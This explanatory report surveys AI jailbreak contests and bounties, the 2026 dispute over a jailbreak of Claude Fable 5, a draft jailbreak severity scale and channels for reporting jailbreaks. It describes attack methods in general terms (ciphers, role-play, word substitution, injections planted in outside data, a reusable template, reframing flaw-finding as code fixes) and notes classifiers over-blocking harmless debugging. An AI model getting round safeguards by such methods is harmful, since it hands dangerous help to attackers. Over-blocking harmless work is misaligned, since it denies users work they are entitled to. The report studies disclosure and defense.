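Jenna Burrell, the research director at Data & Society, told Metz that people like Albert belonged to a tradition going back to the phone phreaks. The motives are similar. Joe Engressia and the callers on the "2111" line mostly wanted to explore the phone system, and most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed were curious about what a model would do. Other users, like the early iPhone jailbreakers, wanted a feature the company had left out. Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* notes that some members of r/ChatGPT were trying to use the chatbot as a therapist.

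Pliny's release-day posts most closely resemble the software crackers' race to be first with a new game. Crackers earned status from the finished copy and hid how they had made it, whereas jailbreakers often earn theirs by publishing the method, which also gives the company a chance to block it. A cracked game kept working however many people had it, but a popular jailbreak attracts attention that gets it blocked. Anyone who wants a jailbreak to last, whether for private amusement or for crime, therefore has a reason to keep it off public forums.

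## Contests and bounties for AI jailbreaks

In early 2023, when Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI was considering a bounty program, nobody was paying people like Walker and Albert for their jailbreaks. OpenAI opened a bug bounty program that year, but it didn't pay for jailbreaks. Anyone who wanted a prize for breaking a model had to enter a contest, and the first big contests set targets that could do little harm.

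### HackAPrompt and DEF CON 31

The 2023 online competition HackAPrompt drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023). Each of its ten challenges gave a model an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence into Spanish, with a gap for the entrant's text. The entrant had to make the model print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. These targets allowed a program to check every entry, and nobody had to generate anything dangerous. Entrants earned more points for harder challenges and lost points for long prompts. A success against ChatGPT counted double because it had been the toughest of the three models in trials.

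The organizers had followed the best practice of the time and thought their challenges were robust. Entrants solved nine of the ten within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. About 560,000 prompts were tried in the practice area and 7.7% of them worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 submitted for scoring. Entrants weren't penalized for failed attempts, so they could keep trying and submit only what worked.

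Prizes totaled $37,500, and the winning team got $5,000 in cash, $7,000 in credits and a hat. Schulhoff and colleagues published both sets of prompts. They acknowledged that an attacker could adapt the techniques to request something harmful instead of a silly phrase.

In August 2023, 2,244 people attacked models from eight companies at the DEF CON 31 hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to attempt up to 21 challenges, such as making a model get its math wrong or invent political history. They produced 17,469 conversations. Independent judges awarded points for successful entries, and the three top scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

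The organizers published a report and a dataset the following year. In their summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), they noted that the most successful strategies were hard to tell apart from ordinary prompting. Asking for a story or a role-play worked, as did speaking with authority about a subject. Outsiders could not use the dataset to compare companies' safeguards, because it did not identify the company behind each answer and some companies had supplied research models with little safety training.

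Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organizers, told ITPro Today that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate prompts and more about chatbots that confirm users' misconceptions. That conclusion fits an event where most people had under an hour and many challenges concerned false facts, but it is less useful for judging how well a model would resist a few determined experts.

### Anthropic's public challenge

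For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its constitutional classifiers. Entrants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) records 339 entrants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Valen Tagliabue, a previous HackAPrompt winner, was first. Anthropic accepted the jailbreak from a team of two, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, as universal. A third winner's method was borderline because it needed changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last one. Anthropic gave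 extra prizes to the two winners who had missed the advertised ones and paid out $55,000 in all.

Grading was harder than at HackAPrompt because a program cannot check advice about chemical weapons by looking for a fixed phrase. Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from a model that had no safeguards and decide whether enough details matched. The grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper on the same defense, describes a grader that required an answer to cover a minimum number of expected topics and also considered whether it was technically sound and gave concrete steps.

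Anthropic pointed out two ways its challenge was easier than a real attack. Entrants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on its normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them and update the defense. However, a serious attacker could spend longer than a week.

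Anthropic named the winners and described their methods only in general terms, such as ciphers, role-play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. This gave other developers some idea of what to defend against without providing prompts that anyone could copy.

### The Gray Swan arena

The security company Gray Swan runs an online arena where people attack AI models for prizes. In March and April 2025 it held a month-long contest sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. Entrants attacked agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. In one scenario, they had to make a shopping assistant buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14. The shops and tools were simulated.

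In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 AI models and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about once in every 29 attempts. Entrants broke every model repeatedly. The $171,800 prize pool rewarded speed and first breaks as well as the total number of successes. An automated system judged entries first, and entrants could appeal to experts from the British and American government institutes, so the companies that made the models did not make the final decision on whether an attack had succeeded.

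Prompt injections planted in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. One reusable template, into which an attacker could insert almost any request, worked for 58% of the forbidden behaviors on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and for 33% on two other companies' models. Someone who reports such an attack to one company and then publishes it may therefore put the customers of several others at risk.

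Gray Swan and the institute selected 4,700 successful attacks to test future models. They planned to release test cases but keep a private leaderboard, to keep developers from training against known attacks and criminals from copying them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also includes shortened examples of successful attacks.

The arena has since held six rounds of a prompt injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes a further three-week public bounty that it is sponsoring with other developers, and calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

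Gray Swan can admit almost anyone to these contests because a winning entry usually gets an AI model to leak a made-up medical record or empty a simulated account. A winning entry in a contest about biological weapons might contain real instructions, and companies have mostly kept those contests closed.

### From no payment to $50,000

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a program that paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of safeguards it had not yet released. According to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the jailbreak had to be new and get answers to a set number of specific harmful questions. Anthropic also disclosed in its announcement that it already had a private program for safety flaws in its released models' answers. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) was therefore not quite right when it reported that no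 technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found such flaws.

Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum bounty to $25,000 in May 2025 for a program that closed on May 18. Four days later it moved the participants to a second program, for its new model Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal biological-weapons jailbreaks that people had seen on public forums, which could help it learn about methods their inventors didn't intend to report. A later Anthropic program offers up to $35,000, and since July 2026 the company has also accepted reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 through a HackerOne channel.

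Bounties for universal jailbreaks were still unusual in mid-2025. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers that July, only Anthropic offered one. OpenAI (2025) made its first offer the same month, with $25,000 for a single prompt that got ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 for the first team that got all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI (2025) repeated the offer for GPT-5 in August and added that the prompt must not set off the system's moderation.

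| Program | Model | Questions for one jailbreak | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Told to entrants only | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 |

On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that do not count as ordinary security flaws. It pays for reports of problems such as prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time, harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, and ways around account bans. It does not pay for jailbreaks. OpenAI gave rude language and easily searchable information as examples of outputs it did not want reported, and told people interested in more serious jailbreaks to apply for its private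 campaigns.

The next private campaign opened in April and covered GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex desktop app. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a permanent private program, added GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI will pay up to $172,000 for a conventional security flaw, more than three times as much.

### Who may enter and what they may say

Except for the public challenge of February 2025, these jailbreak bounties have been open only to people the company invited or accepted. Anthropic said that keeping the group small let it give timely feedback, which is also the usual argument for private software bounties. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and also invites people from its list of trusted testers. A skilled applicant, such as a 22-year-old student with a popular jailbreak on Reddit, might be someone OpenAI needs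 but have little to put on the application.

OpenAI also decides who has won and can make smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion. Its published rules include no appeal to an outside body like the one in Gray Swan's contest.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires every participant to sign an NDA covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". On a plain reading, a winner may not publish the prompt, even after OpenAI has blocked it, or show anyone the model's answers. A participant whose claim OpenAI rejects may not publish the emails that explain why. The published terms give no end date for these duties.

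An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticizes these programs for their narrow scope and the experience they demand. It also objects that OpenAI does not disclose which reports it has accepted or rejected, and why. When the essay appeared, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six vulnerabilities, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. Outsiders cannot tell why these numbers were so low. The essay favors the explanation that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but few people may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have been reluctant to pay.

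The essay also criticizes the requirement that a flaw work at least half the time, because a terrorist would need a jailbreak to work only once. OpenAI wrote that rule for prompt injections, so the criticism is partly misdirected, but it does apply to how companies define a universal jailbreak. Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's first program counted only a single method that answered all ten questions. He thought a jailbreak that answered some of them would still have shown a worrying gap. A company that pays only for complete success gives testers little reason to report a method that answers seven questions, even though an attacker may need only one of those answers.

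### The case for secrecy

The companies have a better reason for secrecy than Zoom had when it tried to stop Jonathan Leitschuh from discussing its camera flaw. A successful entry in a biology bounty may contain detailed help with a weapon, and an attacker could learn from the questions which steps the company considers most difficult. Blocking the winning prompt does not make it safe to publish, because people may be able to reword it, as users did with DAN.

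OpenAI makes a similar argument about its own research. It developed four scenarios involving new biological threats for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It has not published the scenarios because they might help someone carry out such a threat, but it showed them to selected outside experts. It also left details of its safeguards out of the public document.

These reasons justify an NDA that covers dangerous answers and, at least for a time, the prompts that produced them, but not one that covers everything a participant learns. Anthropic published how many people had entered its 2025 challenge, how long they had worked, how many had won and how often its grader had failed, without releasing a dangerous answer. OpenAI doubled its reward in July 2026 without saying whether anyone had won the earlier one. A participant could describe how OpenAI handled a report without helping anyone build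 a weapon, but the NDA appears to forbid that too. Participants who can't complain in public have less leverage if they think the company has judged them unfairly.

### What the testing found

In Anthropic's 2024 program, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get a prototype system to answer ten questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The version in the public challenge refused far fewer, and 3,700 hours of attacks produced one clear universal jailbreak and one borderline case. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced it. HackerOne helped organize its human testing, and government and private specialists attacked various versions.

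Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, outside testers in another bounty program spent over 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that Fable 5 is safer than the model in the public challenge, where testers found one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average. If testers found them at the same rate in Fable 5, they would still have about a 76% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours.

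Specialists with inside information have been more successful than bounty hunters. FAR.AI, a research organization that tests safeguards, got past all of GPT-5's real-time protections before the model's release in 2025. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that OpenAI dealt with the problem before launch and that FAR.AI would publish more after a disclosure period. The UK AI Security Institute later found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with hacking. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model acted as an agent (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

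OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more heavily than any earlier model. It used the equivalent of 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. To see whether the best jailbreak made the model less capable, OpenAI switched off the blocking and gave the model a set of hacking tasks. The model completed 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Four private firms also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch.

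The UK institute nevertheless found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round of its tests, and these also left the model's abilities largely intact. Its testers had privileged access that let them read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

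In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 29, 2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, withstood everything FAR.AI tried, and it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break, and the costs varied more than a hundredfold across the four models. These results are consistent with the British ones, since OpenAI had by then worked on the jailbreaks the institute reported.

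Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's refusal tests of one of them, Astra, do not show how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak.

If a search costs at least $14,000, as FAR.AI estimates, a tester needs at least a 28% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 bounty to break even. The comparison is rough because FAR.AI's tests and OpenAI's five questions are different tasks. Still, an independent researcher facing those odds might reasonably prefer to look for a conventional security flaw or post a lesser jailbreak online for attention.

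## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found that Anthropic's new public model, Claude Fable 5, would point out security flaws in software if they worded the request as ordinary programming work. Amazon told US officials, and about a day later the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut the model off for everyone.

### From release to return

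Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the two decisive days, mostly from unnamed sources. Anthropic has confirmed the main events and their dates.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to approved users | Anthropic |
| June 11, evening | Amazon calls officials and shares its report; at least five other companies call by the next morning | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
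| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official, in Axios |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat | An unnamed source at Anthropic, in Axios |
| June 12, about 5:30 p.m. | The White House sends a letter imposing export controls | Axios; Anthropic confirms the order |
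| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios; Anthropic confirms the suspension |
| June 26 | The government lets some US organizations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Many of its employees were born abroad and needed the models for their work.

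Amazon neither confirmed nor denied making the calls. A spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Axios does not say when Amazon first told Anthropic, but the calls came only two days after the release. Google's Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix a flaw before publishing it, even when attackers are already using it.

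### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it.

By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and added new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Claude model, to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code instead, and manually turned the answers, in several steps, into scripts that tested the fixes.

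Anthropic makes the results sound a little more serious. It acknowledges that the method got past Fable 5's safeguards and that the model identified several vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two accounts may describe the same output, because one way to test a patch is to try the attack and see whether it fails. Bugtraq's subscribers had wanted exploits partly to test patches.

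### The administration's case

Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the same abilities from the public. An official who heard on a Thursday night that someone had gotten past those safeguards had no quick way to tell how much of the model's ability the method could unlock. A jailbreak of another company's model would have caused less alarm, since an administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos.

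David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, defended the order on X. According to The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by acting on the report, but had been "overly confident".

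The news site Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. This is the most alarming claim and the one with the weakest support. The Executive Brief notes that it was unclear how officials had formed this suspicion or what evidence they had. Even if they were right, the danger depended on whether the jailbreak gave the group anything it could not get from another model.

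Sacks and the source at Anthropic disagree about how much chance the company had to respond. Sacks says Amodei refused a request, while the source describes a 90-minute deadline and an unexplained threat. Both accounts could be partly true, since officials had reportedly been talking to the company for hours before the deadline. Anthropic's post about the episode mentions neither a deadline nor a refusal.

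### Anthropic's tests and Moussouris's objection

To defend itself, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin.

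These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous in themselves. They are weaker evidence of what the same wording might have produced with harder code, a reasonable concern for officials. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities unique to Mythos, but it also had a commercial interest in resuming sales.

Moussouris didn't think the technique was a jailbreak. People who defend computer systems need to ask a model to fix a file, explain the fix and write a test for it, and she called this the most valuable thing AI can do for them. She joked about printing T-shirts calling the researchers' request a munition, as protesters did with encryption code in the 1990s, when the US government restricted its export.

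Moussouris also knew how export controls could go wrong. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of weapons and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it covered people who reported vulnerabilities or responded to break-ins. She was one of the American experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

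Moussouris has unusual expertise and put her name to her opinion, but Anthropic chose her as its reviewer. The public therefore knows about Amazon's report mainly from her and from Anthropic, which the report embarrassed.

On June 15, dozens of security experts, including Moussouris, published an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. Moussouris said her colleagues had not read the report, so the letter is better evidence of how much they valued the models than of what Amazon had found. CyberScoop also quoted Senator Mark Warner, who asked whether national security was really the motive. He noted that the administration had been willing to weaken other export controls and had been openly hostile toward Anthropic.

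### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The Commerce Secretary had issued the order because the old safeguards had supposedly failed. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

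The 99% figure applies to a single technique, and Anthropic's post gives no figure for reworded versions. After OpenAI blocked familiar jailbreaks in 2023, random typos got some of them working again.

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defense. Anthropic did block the technique, but admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In July, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes one false positive. Its author asked Fable 5 about jailbreak research while writing the article, and the classifier passed the question to Opus 4.8.

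Whenever the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so someone who repeats the method may get much the same answer from it. The block improves security only if the same wording could have gotten something from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 cannot provide.

Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find vulnerabilities that other widely available models can find, but not those that only Fable 5 can. The classifier may have to tell the two apart before anyone knows what flaws the code contains, which helps explain why Anthropic set such a wide safety margin.

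### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

When Amazon's report reached Washington, companies and officials had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. They will probably need one for a long time. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos for defensive work. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. The level depends on four axes:

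| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth: how many tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort an attack takes once someone knows the technique | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
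| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can learn the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The evaluator scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the evaluator adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The evaluator can raise this level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block it.

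Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real vulnerability in Log4j, a logging component that many programs use. Attackers could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to discover the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that worked only on Log4Shell would have scored zero for breadth, but the evaluator could have raised the final level because the flaw was new, critical and in software used worldwide.

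If someone used the same jailbreak today and got the same answer, the jailbreak would be CJS-0. Log4Shell is now public and every scanner detects it, so the answer would give an attacker no new capability.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would probably be CJS-0 too. It might score high for discoverability, since any programmer could think of asking a model to fix code, but the scale's first rule would make it CJS-0 before discoverability was scored. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, and that rule would settle the dispute in Anthropic's favor. The rule is still sensible, because blocking help that Claude Haiku 4.5 also provides does little to stop an attacker.

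The rule also makes each company's scores depend on its competitors. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reported that it could jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. If a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool, poor safeguards at one company will lower the severity scores of jailbreaks at another. Scores could then fall even as attackers gain access to more dangerous help.

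A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score once it is public. A finder who thinks a company has underrated a report therefore has an incentive to raise the score by posting the method, much as Bugtraq's subscribers put pressure on vendors.

### What CVSS got wrong

Anthropic modeled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The newsletter Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid start but warns companies not to repeat the mistakes made with CVSS. For years, US government agencies relied mainly on CVSS scores to decide how quickly they had to patch a flaw. The basic score measures how severe a flaw could be in theory, not whether attackers are using it or can reach the affected computer. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to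 fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random.

CISA has since replaced the federal rules based on CVSS with a decision method called SSVC. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, an organization that follows EPSS can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work.

A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way. Anthropic's four axes would give a technique the same score against a customer service chatbot, where it might do little damage, and against an agent that controls a company's live systems, where it could be disastrous. The draft does improve on the basic CVSS score by including how soon attackers could obtain and use a technique. Anthropic has also said it would respond immediately to the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone was using to cripple power grids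 or banks.

Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale that others use to judge their products. It would prefer an independent owner such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing AIVSS, its own scale for flaws in AI systems. The newsletter's author is a founding member of AIVSS and so has an interest in its success, but the concern about ownership is well founded. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has dealt with several developers as a tester. He reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that they listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

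By November, the effort to create a standard had expanded beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, had proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks that considers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's axes. An industry-wide scale would make ratings easier to compare, but the companies being evaluated would still control it.

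### A channel for hacking jailbreaks

Security researchers can use Anthropic's new HackerOne program to report possible jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Anthropic's two posts introducing the program mention no reward, NDA or timetable for publishing findings, so the program looks more like an ordinary software vendor's address for reporting vulnerabilities than one of the invitation-only biology bounties.

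The safeguards do not cover methods for extracting Claude's system prompt, because Anthropic does not consider them a security risk and publishes those prompts itself. Part of what Pliny posted in June would therefore not count as a jailbreak here, even if it was genuine. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. It promised to start work on preliminary defenses as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class, but set no deadline for less severe ones.

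### Why the order fell on the vendor

In the earlier cases, legal action came more slowly and usually targeted the people who found or shared a method. The Secret Service first visited Craig Neidorf 11 months after *Phrack* printed the E911 file. Film studios sued Eric Corley about three months after DeCSS appeared. The government restricted Fable 5 about a day after warning calls from Amazon, whose researchers had found the technique, but the restrictions fell on Anthropic and its customers. The closest precedent is New York's investigation of Apple for responding too slowly to the FaceTime bug.

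The order took effect quickly because Anthropic hosted the model and could switch it off in an evening. Nobody could have done that to DVD players or to copies of an open-weight model.

The government's evidence had a weakness similar to that in Neidorf's trial, where a $13 pamphlet discredited BellSouth's claims about its document. In 2026 officials acted on Amazon's report, and Anthropic then showed that older and weaker models could do the same work. After Neidorf's trial, Dorothy Denning suggested that the government consult neutral experts, which would have helped here too. The comparison has limits, since officials may have had unpublished intelligence, and Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic, whereas BellSouth was the supposed victim of a crime.

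One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". An official said any model as capable as Mythos would now have to go through the administration. Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, notify it of significant jailbreaks, and join a vulnerability clearinghouse created by a June 2 executive order.

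A vendor that could lose its main product over a disputed jailbreak has a strong reason to respond quickly to reports, but also a reason to make its classifiers stricter than security requires, as Anthropic did with routine debugging. Whoever finds the jailbreak also gains leverage, especially a large company whose calls officials will answer. A hostile competitor could use that leverage as easily as a worried partner, and officials with only a day to decide would have trouble telling the two apart.

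## Reporting channels and legal protection for AI researchers

Amazon's researchers worked for a company that could reach the White House directly, while someone who finds a jailbreak alone has to work out which form to fill in. Such a finder might, for example, have a universal jailbreak that gets detailed help with a chemical weapon from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Posting it on X would give it to attackers before the companies could block it, so the finder wants to tell all four first and publish something later.

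This could easily happen. In the Gray Swan contest, a single template worked on three companies' models. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, and Gleave wrote that research by one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public.

### What each company accepts

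Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any definite way to report a jailbreak. The finder's options looked like this:

| Channel | What it accepts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Private bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic | Jailbreaks for help with weapons of mass destruction, from accepted applicants | An NDA; no publication without the company's consent |
| Anthropic's HackerOne channel | Hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5, from anyone | No NDA and no payment; the finder agrees a publication date with Anthropic and may tell other affected companies |
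| Google's in-product feedback | Complaints about particular answers | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Problems with its models, including Grok | No reward |

The HackerOne channel has the best terms, but it doesn't accept chemical weapons jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the channel because the government had just forced Fable 5 offline over a hacking jailbreak, rather than because hacking is the more serious risk. Anthropic may also have wanted tighter control over reports that contain weapons instructions. That would justify restricting what the finder publishes, but not refusing reports from people outside the bounty.

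They also wrote that a researcher outside the bounties had nowhere safe to send a weapons jailbreak. This slightly overstates the gap at Anthropic, whose general bug bounty policy of May 2026 excluded jailbreaks from payment but gave an email address for reporting them. However, providing an address does not commit Anthropic to act on the reports.

Google says it has no disclosure program for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. They tried the two alternatives Google offers. Users can mark an answer as unsafe with the thumbs-down button, but they get no acknowledgment. They can also use a form to report content that is illegal in their country, but Google warns there that it may not act on a submission. Neither option has a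 place to describe the jailbreak method, which Google would need to know to block it.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes problems with its models from its bounty, but it directs people to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper used that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the problem without telling him, but a finder who hears nothing can't know whether it is safe to publish.

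Companies may have a legal reason to leave reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone sue the developer for negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later withdrew its support. This shows that AI companies worry about liability, but not that the worry explains any particular unanswered report.

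### Telling the second company

If one company accepts the report, the finder may not be free to warn others. Participants in Anthropic's private program need its express consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed, and OpenAI's NDA covers all findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that neither company's terms clearly let a participant warn another company whose model has the same weakness. A finder who joins OpenAI's program first might therefore break a contract by reporting the weakness to Google.

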